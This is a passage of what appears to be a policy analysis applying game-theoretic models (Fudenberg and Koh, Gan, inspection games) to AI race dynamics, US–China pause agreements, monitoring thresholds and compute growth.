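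In their worked example, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5, the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Pacing together forever is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.40, for each unit of current profit. Racing together is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or 0.34. Both firms would rather pace, as comparing 0.9 with 0.5 implies.

That is what the firms would choose if they could choose jointly. Whether either would stick to it depends on how each expects the other to respond. Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm goes at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, a laggard races until it catches up. A leader may race a little further, but then pauses until either safety or the laggard catches up. Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then move along it, pausing first if they are slightly above it.

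| Effective hazard | In the example | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the same as in the joint comparison because the model caps speed at 1. A firm that races can therefore never do worse than it would in a joint race, and if a joint race is better for it than joint pacing, it will leave any pacing arrangement. The upper cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down alone loses some growth without being spared any damage from its rival, as it would be if both slowed down. The danger must therefore be greater before a firm will slow down against a rival that never does. The width of the middle region is (1 − g)β, so it exists only because the firms hurt each other's profits.

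At 0.9, the example is in that middle region. Fudenberg and Koh start one firm slightly ahead, at the threshold, and let it slow down until the other catches up. If both follow the pacing strategy, they then pace together permanently and safely. If the rival is a committed racer, the leader has given up its lead for only a brief period of safety, and its payoff is 0.3396 instead of the 0.3448 it would have got by racing from the start. A unilateral slowdown can therefore start a lasting pause or turn out to be a small mistake, and the firm that slows down can't tell which from its own payoffs.

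Higher risk, faster safety research and more patience all favour pacing. Faster safety research also makes a race less dangerous, but it reduces the extra growth from racing by a larger amount. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9 and g rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. Patience matters only if the hazard grows during a race, since a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous stages. Even very fast safety research doesn't rule out racing when the underlying risk is low enough.

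If safety starts far behind, a leader that follows the pacing strategy races forever, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth and being exposed to disaster in the meantime. This result is worrying if current models are already well beyond what safety research can handle.

The threat behind grim trigger also works here. Fudenberg and Koh show that, if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, the threat can sustain permanent pacing exactly when both firms prefer permanent pacing to a permanent race. There is no separate minimum weight on the future, like the 0.32 above, because the rival reacts instantly and the defector never gets a round of T.

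### Hiding models until release

That advantage disappears if firms can develop in private. In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each model stays hidden for a fixed lag before deployment. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead that its rival cannot undo by racing later. Below the lower cutoff, pacing cannot last, however short the lag. Above the upper cutoff, it can survive any lag. In between, if the hazard also stays below the upper cutoff at every distance, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag.

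That maximum rises sharply with the danger. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, their formula gives about 0.61 units of time, long enough for a firm that cheats to earn 84% more profit than if it had paced. With a constant hazard of 0.6, both firms still prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but the maximum is only 0.09, so they need much more openness than they would under a severe danger.

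Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, such as staff from METR, as a way to shorten the lag. Their model probably understates the need for them. It assumes that a hidden model earns nothing and endangers nobody until release, whereas labs already use unreleased models to build the next ones. (Another paper by the same pair, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, takes up firms that see each other stop only after a delay.)

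### What people do in the laboratory

The theory allows both racing and restraint over a wide range of conditions, so it helps to know which people choose under those conditions. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played prisoner's dilemmas for money. In the repeated games, players kept the same partner for the whole game, saw every choice that partner made, and knew the chance that the game would continue after each round, which corresponds to δ. They then played new games, so they could learn from experience. The table shows how many cooperated in the opening round.

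| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation also pays against a partner as likely to defect as not | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Players learned to defect in games where defection was the only equilibrium. In games where cooperation could also be an equilibrium, about half of them cooperated, and experience made little difference on average. But by the seventh game, cooperation ranged from almost nobody in some treatments to nearly nine in ten players in others.

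Much of the spread comes from S, the payoff for holding back alone. S does not appear in the grim-trigger condition, which assumes that the partner will cooperate until provoked, but real players aren't sure of that. If the partner is equally likely to follow grim trigger or to always defect, restraint is the better choice only when δ is at least (T − R + P − S)/(T − S). With Gan's payoffs, this threshold is 0.42, compared with 0.32 under the grim-trigger condition. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that between those two values, people cooperate about as rarely as they do in one-shot games. Cooperation becomes common only when δ is well above the higher value, so that restraint is the better choice even for someone who doubts the partner. With Gan's payoffs, a player needs to be 79% sure that its partner is following grim trigger when δ is 0.35, but only 3% sure when δ is 0.9.

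Experience also makes people respond more to the chance of another round. Using typical payoffs, the survey estimates that raising that chance from about 10% to 90% increases cooperation by 13 percentage points in people's first game and by 61 points in their fifteenth. Washington and Beijing would be playing their first game, at least on AI. Players were also 12 points more likely to cooperate if their previous partner had opened by cooperating, even though the new partner was usually someone else. This gives some reason to think that keeping small agreements now could help larger ones later.

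In 15 of the 17 treatments for which researchers had estimated strategies, three simple ones accounted for most play: always defecting, grim trigger (cooperate until the partner defects, then always defect) and tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move). When players knew in advance which round would be the last, cooperation tended to collapse as that round approached, but usually not as early as the first round, when theory predicts it would.

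### Where states differ from the models

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Some differences between these governments and the firms in their model would make restraint easier. The firms lose only their own profits in a disaster, so a government that also counted its citizens' lives would have more reason to pace. Intense rivalry is also less of an obstacle than one might expect, because as β approaches α, each side's progress harms its rival nearly as much as it helps that side. Both sides then gain almost nothing by racing together, and the lower cutoff falls towards zero.

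Other differences are more damaging. Firms in these models can always retaliate, because a lead brings more profit but never the power to shut down a rival. A state that expected a breakout to end the game would have no reason to fear retaliation in later rounds. The players in the laboratory saw every move, but a government can run a project for months in a building that no foreign inspector has entered. States also change leaders, so they don't act as single players with a steady δ. A president in a final term knows when their last round will be, and a successor may feel no obligation to honour the bargain or carry out the threat behind it.

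The safety threshold may be the hardest assumption to replace. Both firms know exactly where it is and how fast it is moving, so they know what speed counts as pacing and can recognise a defection. No such threshold exists for real AI systems, and two governments that disagreed about how dangerous current models were would also disagree about whether either had already crossed one.

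## Secret progress, slow detection and distrust

Inspectors and spies can't guarantee that they will find a hidden AI project, so a government considering a pause needs to know how likely detection has to be.

Let d be the probability that a secret defection comes to light early enough for the other side to resume its own development. If it does, both sides end up racing and the cheat receives P. If it doesn't, the cheat receives T. Cheating is therefore worth dP + (1 − d)T on average, and complying is at least as good when

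d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The right side is the same as in the grim-trigger condition, because a defector there also gets a mixture of T and P. With Gan's payoffs (T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0) it is again 32%. A cheater gains 0.7 if the cheating succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is discovered, so cheating is worthwhile only if success is more than twice as likely as discovery. A treaty can therefore hold even if inspectors would probably miss a hidden project.

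The threshold depends heavily on how much an unanswered breakout is worth. If it were worth 10 instead of 3.2, the other side would need an 83% chance of discovering a breakout in time.

### Where the calculation comes from

Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned work on it. In their models, called inspection games, an inspector can check only some of what the other player does, and that player may gain by breaking the rules.

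Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, begins with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If the fine is twenty times the fare, checking one passenger in twenty is enough to make dodging the fare as expensive as paying it. In his arms control model, he applies the same reasoning to states and derives the threshold given above.

In the Munich example, some passengers still dodge the fare, because if everyone paid, the inspectors would have no reason to spend money on checks. Inspectors who trusted a treaty partner could become lax for the same reason. One remedy is to commit to inspections in advance. Avenhaus shows that a credible announcement can secure compliance even when inspectors sometimes raise false alarms.

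The timing of detection also matters. The nuclear safeguards system aims to deter states from diverting material "by the risk of early detection". *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) starts from that phrase and distinguishes two ways to model it. In some games, the cheat gains a little more with each day before discovery, while in others discovery is worthless after a critical time. The International Atomic Energy Agency bases its critical times on how long it takes to turn material into the metal parts of a bomb, from seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium. No agency has worked out equivalent times for AI, and these times would get shorter as stocks of chips grew.

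### Deterring a breakout and preventing one

At the 32% threshold, a country that tried to break out anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Gan therefore distinguishes deterrence, which makes cheating not worth the risk, from keeping the chance of a successful breakout below some tolerable level. In his model, where findings arrive at random at a constant average rate, reducing that chance to 5% would take nearly eight times as many findings per month as deterrence.

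Whether that extra effort is worthwhile depends on how much a government trusts its estimate of the rival's payoffs. A bank can absorb the losses from a few clerks who misjudge their chances of getting away with theft. But if one successful breakout would settle the contest permanently, a single leader who overestimates the prize or underestimates the inspectors is enough to cause disaster.

Deterrence also fails if the threat to resume racing isn't credible. After discovering a breakout, the side that complied has to choose between racing (P) and continuing to wait (S). With Gan's payoffs it races, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But Gan also considers a scenario in which a race that starts immediately has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather stay paused than answer a breakout, so no amount of monitoring deters a laggard. The threat becomes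 credible only after safety research during the pause has made a race easier to survive. So the belief that a race is very likely to end in catastrophe makes a pause attractive, but it can also remove the threat that deters defection.

### A race that can end only once

Inspectors look for a rival that has broken its promise, but a side may also need to know whether its rival has stopped at all. Fudenberg and Koh study the second problem in *Racing to Ruin*, a July 2026 paper separate from their model of firms that can speed up and slow down.

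Two firms develop a technology at the same constant speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. As in the other model, progress raises a firm's own profits and lowers its rival's, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. But this model has no safety threshold. While either firm is still developing, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, and it never falls as the technology advances. Once both have stopped, there is no further risk of disaster, and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

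A firm developing alone should continue as long as the percentage growth in its profits exceeds the hazard rate. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if two rival firms can each see immediately when the other stops, development ends between two points. The lower one is where a firm developing alone would stop. The upper one, which they call the ceiling, is where a firm would stop if it wrongly believed that its rival was about to stop. Such a firm is too optimistic about racing because it expects to pull ahead, so the danger must be considerable by the time even this firm wants to stop.

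The proof that no race passes the ceiling works backwards. Suppose one firm has already stopped when the other reaches the ceiling. The remaining firm has no rival left to race, and more development is no longer worth the risk, so it stops too. Now suppose both are still racing when they reach the ceiling. Each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and, by the same reasoning, stop immediately. Stopping therefore brings safety with almost no lost ground, so both stop. Each firm relies only on the other to see the stop and respond sensibly, without any treaty or punishment.

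This doesn't mean they stop early. In one of the paper's examples, technology lowers production costs, and the two points are close together, at 0.51 and 0.59 units of development. In another, firms compete for shares of a prize, and with moderate values the formulas put the points at about 1.9 and 3.5. Rivals who see everything might therefore still take the technology nearly twice as far as a monopolist would.

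### When news of a stop travels slowly

Suppose a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. Until then it keeps racing, and the rival falls further behind while still facing the danger. A firm that expects its own stop to go unnoticed for too long therefore does better to keep racing, and so does its rival. Never stopping is then an equilibrium, even though it makes disaster certain and both firms would stop if each could see the other do so immediately.

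In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25. The hazard rate is 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. For each unit of current profit, stopping together is worth 10, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping alone against a rival that never stops is worth 0.74. The ceiling is zero, so if news arrived instantly, both firms would stop immediately.

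In this example, endless racing becomes an equilibrium only when news is delayed by more than 15 units of time on average, even though a race lasts an average of one unit before disaster. The threshold is this high because mutual safety is worth so much more than racing that even a small chance of the news arriving in time justifies stopping. The paper also finds that some equilibria in which both firms stop survive beyond this threshold, so slow news makes a stop harder to reach but doesn't rule it out.

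Faster news creates a different temptation, which is to stop second. A firm that keeps going until it hears that its rival has stopped ends up permanently ahead. While each waits for the other to stop, the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh show that this contest is short when news is fast, because the firm that stops second gains only the extra lead it can build during the delay, while the harm from both racing on doesn't shrink with it. The expected overshoot of the ceiling is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

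### When the rival may never stop

So far each firm has known that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be a "crazy type" that races forever whatever its rival does. Trust is the probability that the rival is not this type. The effect of trust depends on how the firms try to stop.

Two firms might both stop racing at a date they both expect. Each is then tempted to continue past that date until it hears that the other has actually stopped. This protects it against a crazy rival, but if the rival is rational, waiting prolongs the danger until the news arrives. Alternatively, one firm might stop first and hope the other follows. This works only if the rival is rational and learns of the stop before disaster occurs.

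With the numbers above and an average delay of two units, the outcomes fall into three zones.

| Trust in the rival | What rational firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Only race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Either stop at once together or race forever |
| Above 17% | Stop at once together, with only a limited chance of racing forever |

In the middle zone, a firm will stop if it expects a rational rival to stop at the same moment, but it won't stop first. In the top zone, a firm does better by stopping first if its rival would otherwise keep racing, which limits how likely endless racing can be. If each firm sees a 50% chance that the other is rational, two rational firms race forever at most 4% of the time. That limit rises steeply as the perceived chance of a rational rival falls towards 17%.

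Faster news affects the two ways of stopping in opposite directions, so it does not help in every zone. The next table applies the paper's formulas to four delays.

| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 7.9% |

Two firms with trust of 8.3% can stop together when the delay is 4, because waiting for confirmation would mean a long period of danger. Once the delay falls below about 2.3, the danger of waiting is small enough that each firm prefers to see the other stop first, so they can no longer stop together. News is still too slow for either to risk going first, so every equilibrium ends in disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56.

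The recovery is weaker than the collapse. At this level of trust and a news delay of 0.5, the paper's upper bound on the probability that two rational firms race forever is still 90%, and removing the delay lowers it only to about 30%. If trust is below about 5%, no improvement in transparency can stop them from racing.

These trust levels look low because the example assumes such a high hazard rate. If the hazard rate is 0.6 instead of 1 and the delay is 2, the trust level below which every equilibrium ends in disaster is 38% instead of 9%, according to the formulas. A lower hazard rate makes racing less immediately deadly, so a firm has more to lose by stopping when its rival doesn't.

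### How much of this applies to states

A rational government might act like the type that never stops if it thought catastrophe very unlikely, and an opponent would find it hard to distinguish it from an irrational one.

The model's assumption that stopping is permanent fits states worst. A government that pauses first and sees no response can start again, so it loses only the ground it gave up while waiting. A first move therefore sacrifices less than in the model and probably requires less trust. The option to restart also weakens the temptation to stop second, since the side left behind need not stay behind. The result that better transparency can destroy a joint stop therefore applies most clearly to steps that are hard to undo, such as dismantling a chip plant, and much less to switching off a training run for a month.

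Reversibility also has a drawback, because a rival that sees a pause today cannot be sure it will last. Fudenberg and Koh note that the ceiling no longer holds if firms can restart. Threats to resume could support an early stop, but they could also keep a race going longer than if stopping were permanent. In Fudenberg and Koh's other model, where such threats can sustain pacing, joint racing remains an equilibrium for any delay, however short.

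The design of an agreement partly determines how easily states can leave it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements that only verify what states do with agreements that build restrictions into the chips. States can leave the first kind suddenly more easily, but their rivals can also respond immediately. Under the second kind, a state that had secretly learned to get round the restrictions might gain a longer lead, because its rival would first have to disable the restrictions on its own chips. Built-in restrictions could therefore increase the reward for a well-prepared cheat, even though they make the agreement look harder to break.

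*Racing to Ruin* also assumes that when a firm hears its rival has stopped, the news is true. Governments would have less reliable information. Inspectors can confirm that a known data centre is no longer training a model, but there may be another that they don't know about. Suppose a government thinks its rival is as likely to be cheating as complying, and its inspectors would catch a cheat 32% of the time. If they find nothing, the government should still put the chance of cheating at about 40%. So even if inspections are good enough to deter a rival that weighs the risk of being caught, they may do little to reassure a government that fears its rival is reckless.

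Stopping may not end the danger either. If existing models carry a lasting risk, such as theft or misuse, a firm that stops avoids only the additional risk from going further. Fudenberg and Koh find that a severe but constant risk therefore gives the firm no reason to stop. A higher background risk can even prolong the race, because the firms have less of a future to protect.

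## How growing compute shortens the time to answer a breakout

An inspector who would find a hidden project within two years is useful only if the project needs longer than that to succeed. Gan therefore asks how much time a country has to answer a secret advance. He concludes that this time shrinks during a pause, because both countries keep installing chips while their best models stop improving.

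Gan's inputs are illustrative values for a scenario, not estimates. Several come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which presents them as judgments. It puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, and the time China would need to catch up if the United States halted at about a year. In its worked example, full-speed development takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that time. Gan chose the governments' payoffs himself and says that no evidence guides the most important values behind them.

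### Why a halted leader stays ahead for a year

In this model, the laggard advances through its own research and through diffusion of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap shrinks.

Suppose the leader is 30 units ahead and the laggard gains 5 units a month, 1 from its own research and 4 from diffusion. At that speed it is six months behind. If the leader halts, the laggard's speed falls to 3 units a month by the time it has closed half the gap, and to little more than 1 near the end, so it needs 12 months to draw level. In general, if a is the speed of the laggard's own research, G is the gap when the leader halts and k is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, the catch-up time is

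(1/k) × ln(1 + kG/a).

Nobody has directly measured how much of the laggard's progress comes from diffusion, but the formula can also be used to estimate that share from the size of the lead and the time it takes to erase. If a six-month lead takes 12 months to erase, about 80% of the laggard's progress must currently come from diffusion. That share would be 94% if the lead were four months and 58% if it were eight.

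A year of room is enough for the leader to pause alone, but only for that year. In the scenario, a full-speed race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. If the leader pauses alone for 12 months and continues its safety research, the chance falls to 29%. A 12-month mutual pause brings it to 27%, which is hardly better. The advantage of an agreement comes in the second year, since a 24-month mutual pause lowers the chance to 7%. (This assumes that the first country to reach top-expert AI can end the danger from the other's project. If it can't, the figure is 79%.)

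A leader that slows down instead of halting keeps its lead only if its research moves at least as fast as the laggard's. A monthly ceiling on risk, imposed on the leader alone, slows it most towards the end, so the laggard can catch up when the models are most dangerous, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 80% to 97%.

### What deterrence costs and what each side will pay

Under the agreement, both countries stop advancing capabilities but continue safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. If one starts a secret project, inspectors make findings at random, averaging m per month. The other country has a response window of w months in which a finding is still useful, so it learns of the project in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw).

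With the same payoffs as before (T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0 and S = 0.6), that probability must reach 32% to deter cheating. The minimum monitoring is therefore

m = ln[(T − P)/(R − P)] / w = 0.383/w.

With a 12-month window this is 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from cooperating. Gan assumes that monitoring at rate m costs each country 27m, in the same units as the payoffs. A country that refuses the agreement gets P, so it will spend at most R − P = 1.5, enough for 0.0556 findings a month. At that rate, monitoring deters a breakout only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, a higher monitoring rate could still deter cheating, but it would cost so much that both governments would rather race.

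### The clock

In the scenario, installed compute doubles every six months throughout the pause. Research speed doubles only once a year because research has diminishing returns. A laggard that starts cheating after two years faces the same gap as on the first day, but its own research is now four times as fast. Its catch-up time falls by only about half because diffusion is no faster than before.

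| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in months | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The payoff from racing is 1.0, so by month 24 the parties do better by racing than by keeping the agreement. Cooperation is supportable only until month 18.9, when the catch-up time passes 6.89 months. Until then, some level of monitoring both deters cheating and leaves the parties better off than racing.

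An inspection standard that is strict enough when the treaty begins can therefore become too weak later, even if no one relaxes it. Suppose the treaty requires inspectors to find any secret project within a year. A project that starts at month 12 catches up with the leader after 8.6 months, so inspectors who find it after ten months would be too late even though they met the standard.

| Change to the example | Last supportable month |
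|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| Both countries do the same, verified safety research | 25.5 |

The analysis stops at month 31.8 because a country that started cheating after that could not catch up before the planned 36-month pause ended. Each month a government needs to restart shortens the agreement by about four months, so the agreement would be much shorter if the leader disbands its research teams during the pause or expects a long debate before reassembling them.

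Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation less dangerous without making a breakout more attractive. In the simulations, it cuts the chance of catastrophe during a 36-month mutual pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same cut to the 10% chance used to calculate R raises R from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting and monitoring is worth more, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. The extension holds as long as checking the safety research adds less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

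Freezing the frontier during a pause may be hard if safety research continues, because that research may also advance capabilities. In the AI Futures Project's modelling, devoting 25% of compute to safety advances capabilities as much as devoting another 5% to them directly. The group thinks regulators would find it very difficult to tell safety research from capabilities research, and proposes making companies publish the work instead, so that no company benefits from it alone.

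### When the rivals are more alike

In the main example, the laggard's own research would run at only 13% of the leader's speed at the same level of capability. In the next table, the laggard is still six months behind but relies more on its own research and less on diffusion.

| Laggard's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start, in months | Last supportable month |
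|---|---|---|
| 13% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 27% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 42% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 71%, no diffusion | 6.0 | Never supportable |
| 100%, no diffusion | 4.4 | Never supportable |

China may be closer to the middle of this table than to the top. A country with 1.7% of the leader's compute would have a research speed of 13%. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. If compute were the only difference between them, China could do research at about 37% of the American speed under Gan's assumptions, and the agreement would end between month 2.5 and month 8. The comparison is crude, since most of those chips serve customers and neither government controls all the chips on its territory. Still, the headline date depends on the laggard being able to do much less on its own than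 these chip counts suggest.

Cheaper monitoring matters most in these cases. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of about 3.4 months would be enough, so an agreement would be possible even with a laggard that has as much compute as the leader. It would last only until about month 5, when, by the paper's formula, the window becomes too short again.

When the countries are also level in capability, any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. If any lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring can deter cheating, so an agreement between equals requires that a small lead not be decisive. If a breakout becomes decisive after making as much progress as full-speed development makes in its first six months, cooperation is never supportable. If the threshold is the first nine months of progress, cooperation is supportable until month 5.7, and if it is the first twelve, until month 12.4.

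The last date also comes earlier when the countries have unequal prospects in a race. In the main example, each country expects half the control over the outcome if both race. If the leader expects 55% instead, the last date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8, and at 60% to month 2.9. The laggard then gains less from cooperating, but a successful breakout is worth just as much to it.

### When nobody believes the threat to restart

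The threat to restart is credible only if P exceeds S. In the example, restarting gives a country back half the control over the outcome, worth 1.2 after allowing for the risk of catastrophe, but reduces its payoff by 0.8 through development spending and added danger. That leaves a fairly thin margin of 0.4. If the chance of catastrophe in a two-sided race were above about 53% instead of 40%, with everything else unchanged, a country that discovered a breakout would do better not to restart.

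The scenario that supplies the catch-up times is well past that point, at 80%. Gan keeps the milder figures in the main example because, he argues, they describe the stakes as governments see them. When he uses the scenario's own risks, the threat to restart becomes believable only at month 6.1, and cooperation stops being supportable at month 10.4. For the first six months, the agreement would need trust or some other form of retaliation. It would then enforce itself for about four months.

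Making the technology safer doesn't solve the problem. In a version where a race carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat to race is believable from the first day, but the countries gain so little by cooperating that monitoring is worth its price only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 at half the price. The 18.9-month figure therefore applies to governments that fear a race enough to pay for inspectors but would still race if they had to.

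### How much weight the date can bear

The payoffs rest on the assumption that a government values complete control over the outcome four times as much as survival without it. Replacing 4 with 8 in the formulas brings the last date forward to about month 11, and replacing it with 3 pushes it back to about month 30. If control is worth less than twice as much as survival, a country gains nothing by breaking out and nobody needs to deter it. (Between 2 and about 2.7, it is tempted to break out but its rival's threat to restart isn't believable.)

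In the model, the leader loses decisively once the laggard passes its frozen models, but it is also unclear why being overtaken should matter so much. If the laggard cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the laggard overtakes the leader but then has nobody left to learn from and advances slowly on its own research. The leader restarts and still reaches top-expert AI first, at month 39.6. A breakout by this laggard is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance because it allows a crippling cyberattack. If finishing first is what matters, this laggard has little reason to cheat. A laggard with more compute would be harder to overtake again.

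The leader may cheat too. The main example fixes the laggard's window for responding at 12 months, which is generous because the leader's compute is also growing. If the leader's breakout becomes decisive after 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, the laggard's window shrinks faster than the leader's, and the last date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4. If the breakout is decisive only once the leader reaches top-expert AI, the date stays at month 18.9.

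Even before the last date, an agreement can fail because mutual racing remains an equilibrium after both sides have signed and paid. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country certain that its rival will comply is indifferent between complying and cheating, so any doubt tips it towards cheating. More monitoring lets a country comply despite some doubt, but it can tolerate less doubt as the window shrinks. If both countries buy as much monitoring as they are willing to pay for, the formulas imply that, to comply, the laggard must be at least 36% sure of the leader's compliance on the first day, 60% sure at month 12 and 92% sure at month 18, when an agreement is still technically supportable.

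Gan also analyzes each review date separately and gives mutual restraint the same value throughout. Governments that expected the agreement to collapse at month 19 would value restraint at less than 2.5 well before then, which could make the agreement fail sooner. The prospect of renewal could make it last longer. Gan does not solve for either effect. His monitoring costs also leave out the risk that inspectors might learn military secrets, which could lead a government to refuse inspections it could easily afford.

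### If compute stopped growing

The time to answer a breakout shrinks only because compute keeps growing, and the assumed six-month doubling is somewhat fast. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the capacity sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate continued, growth in total capacity would drift towards it. Refitting the model moves the last supportable date to about month 22 with a seven-month doubling and about month 27 with a nine-month doubling. However, these growth figures are global, and the laggard's growth matters most here.

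The returns to compute may be higher than Gan's model assumes, which would have the opposite effect. In the model, ten times the compute makes research about 3.2 times as fast. The AI Futures Project estimates about five times, according to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. With that estimate and the original six-month doubling, the last date is about month 14.

A cap that froze both countries' compute on the first day would keep the window for answering a breakout from shrinking. The laggard's catch-up time would stay at about 15 months throughout the pause, because its research would no longer accelerate while it was catching up. But a cap would lengthen the window only slightly. Against a laggard six months behind with as much compute as the leader, the window would be 5.1 months instead of 4.4, still below the 6.89 months an agreement needs. Slower growth would also help.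 If compute doubled every 18 months, the agreement in the main example would be supportable for just over four years, given a long enough pause.

Even under a perfect cap on compute, better algorithms could keep shortening the time to answer a breakout. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, reports that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. If that continued and sped up secret research equally, the effect would be like doubling compute every seven or eight months. A pause should slow this progress, since the leading labs would stop looking for such improvements, but a cap on chips alone might not. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in training two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used in the experiments that introduced them. Researchers limited to eight of Nvidia's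 H100 chips could still have developed about half of the innovations.

The count leaves out failed experiments, so it understates the compute that innovation required. On the other hand, researchers short of chips would have found ways to use less compute. The compute behind new innovations has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a cap may restrain future research more than it would have restrained past research. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of enforcement methods, warns that regulators must keep lowering the permitted amount of compute as algorithms improve, while better hardware lets the same amount fit into smaller buildings.

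Some supporters of a slowdown want compute to grow anyway. Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed US–China deal, chips keep accumulating while software progress is held back. *Five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by one of the plan's co-authors, argues that governments can physically guard chips, whereas algorithms leak to secret projects. Plentiful compute also lets developers choose safer but less efficient methods, such as models that reason in readable text. The co-author guesses that a well-executed Plan A has a 95% chance of leading to a great future, compared with 50% for a ten-year slowdown enforced only by harsh compute caps and 20% for no slowdown. The 95% depends heavily on good execution, and a colleague of the co-author estimates that such a deal has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years.

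Forethought, a research group, worries about the race that could follow if the agreement fails. It calculates that Plan A would multiply compute a hundredfold by 2033 and roughly a hundredfold again by 2040. A race that began in 2033 would run about 25 times as fast as one without the build-up, and a race that began in 2040 about 600 times as fast. A defector could also immediately adopt the published algorithms that the agreement had forbidden, a jump that Gan's model doesn't include. The co-author agrees that this could leave the world worse off than no slowdown, and relies on both sides being able to destroy each other's data centres if the deal fails.

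Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer but leans towards stopping hardware growth first, because governments can lift a cap later but would be very reluctant to scrap chips they had already paid for. Gan's model gives another reason to impose the cap early. A cap imposed on the first day holds the laggard's catch-up time at about 15 months, compared with about 10 months if the countries wait until month 12. If they wait until month 24, the catch-up time is about 6.6 months, which is already too short for the agreement to survive.

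## What inspectors could and could not detect

In Gan's main example, inspectors deter cheating only if they can find a secret project within an average of 31 months at the start of a pause and 15 months two years later. In practice, inspectors would have to check that declared data centres do only what the agreement allows and that nobody is running undeclared ones.

Inspectors would start with chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are harder to hide than an algorithm that fits on a memory stick. This is largely why the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) ranks computing power among the most promising things to verify.

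### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track because only a few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the AI Futures Project's proposal, notes that all of these firms are in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on one of them. Inspectors at the factories could record each chip and track it to a licensed buyer. American export controls already do part of this, though without Chinese inspectors. If someone diverted chips, more would leave the factories than arrived at declared data centres.

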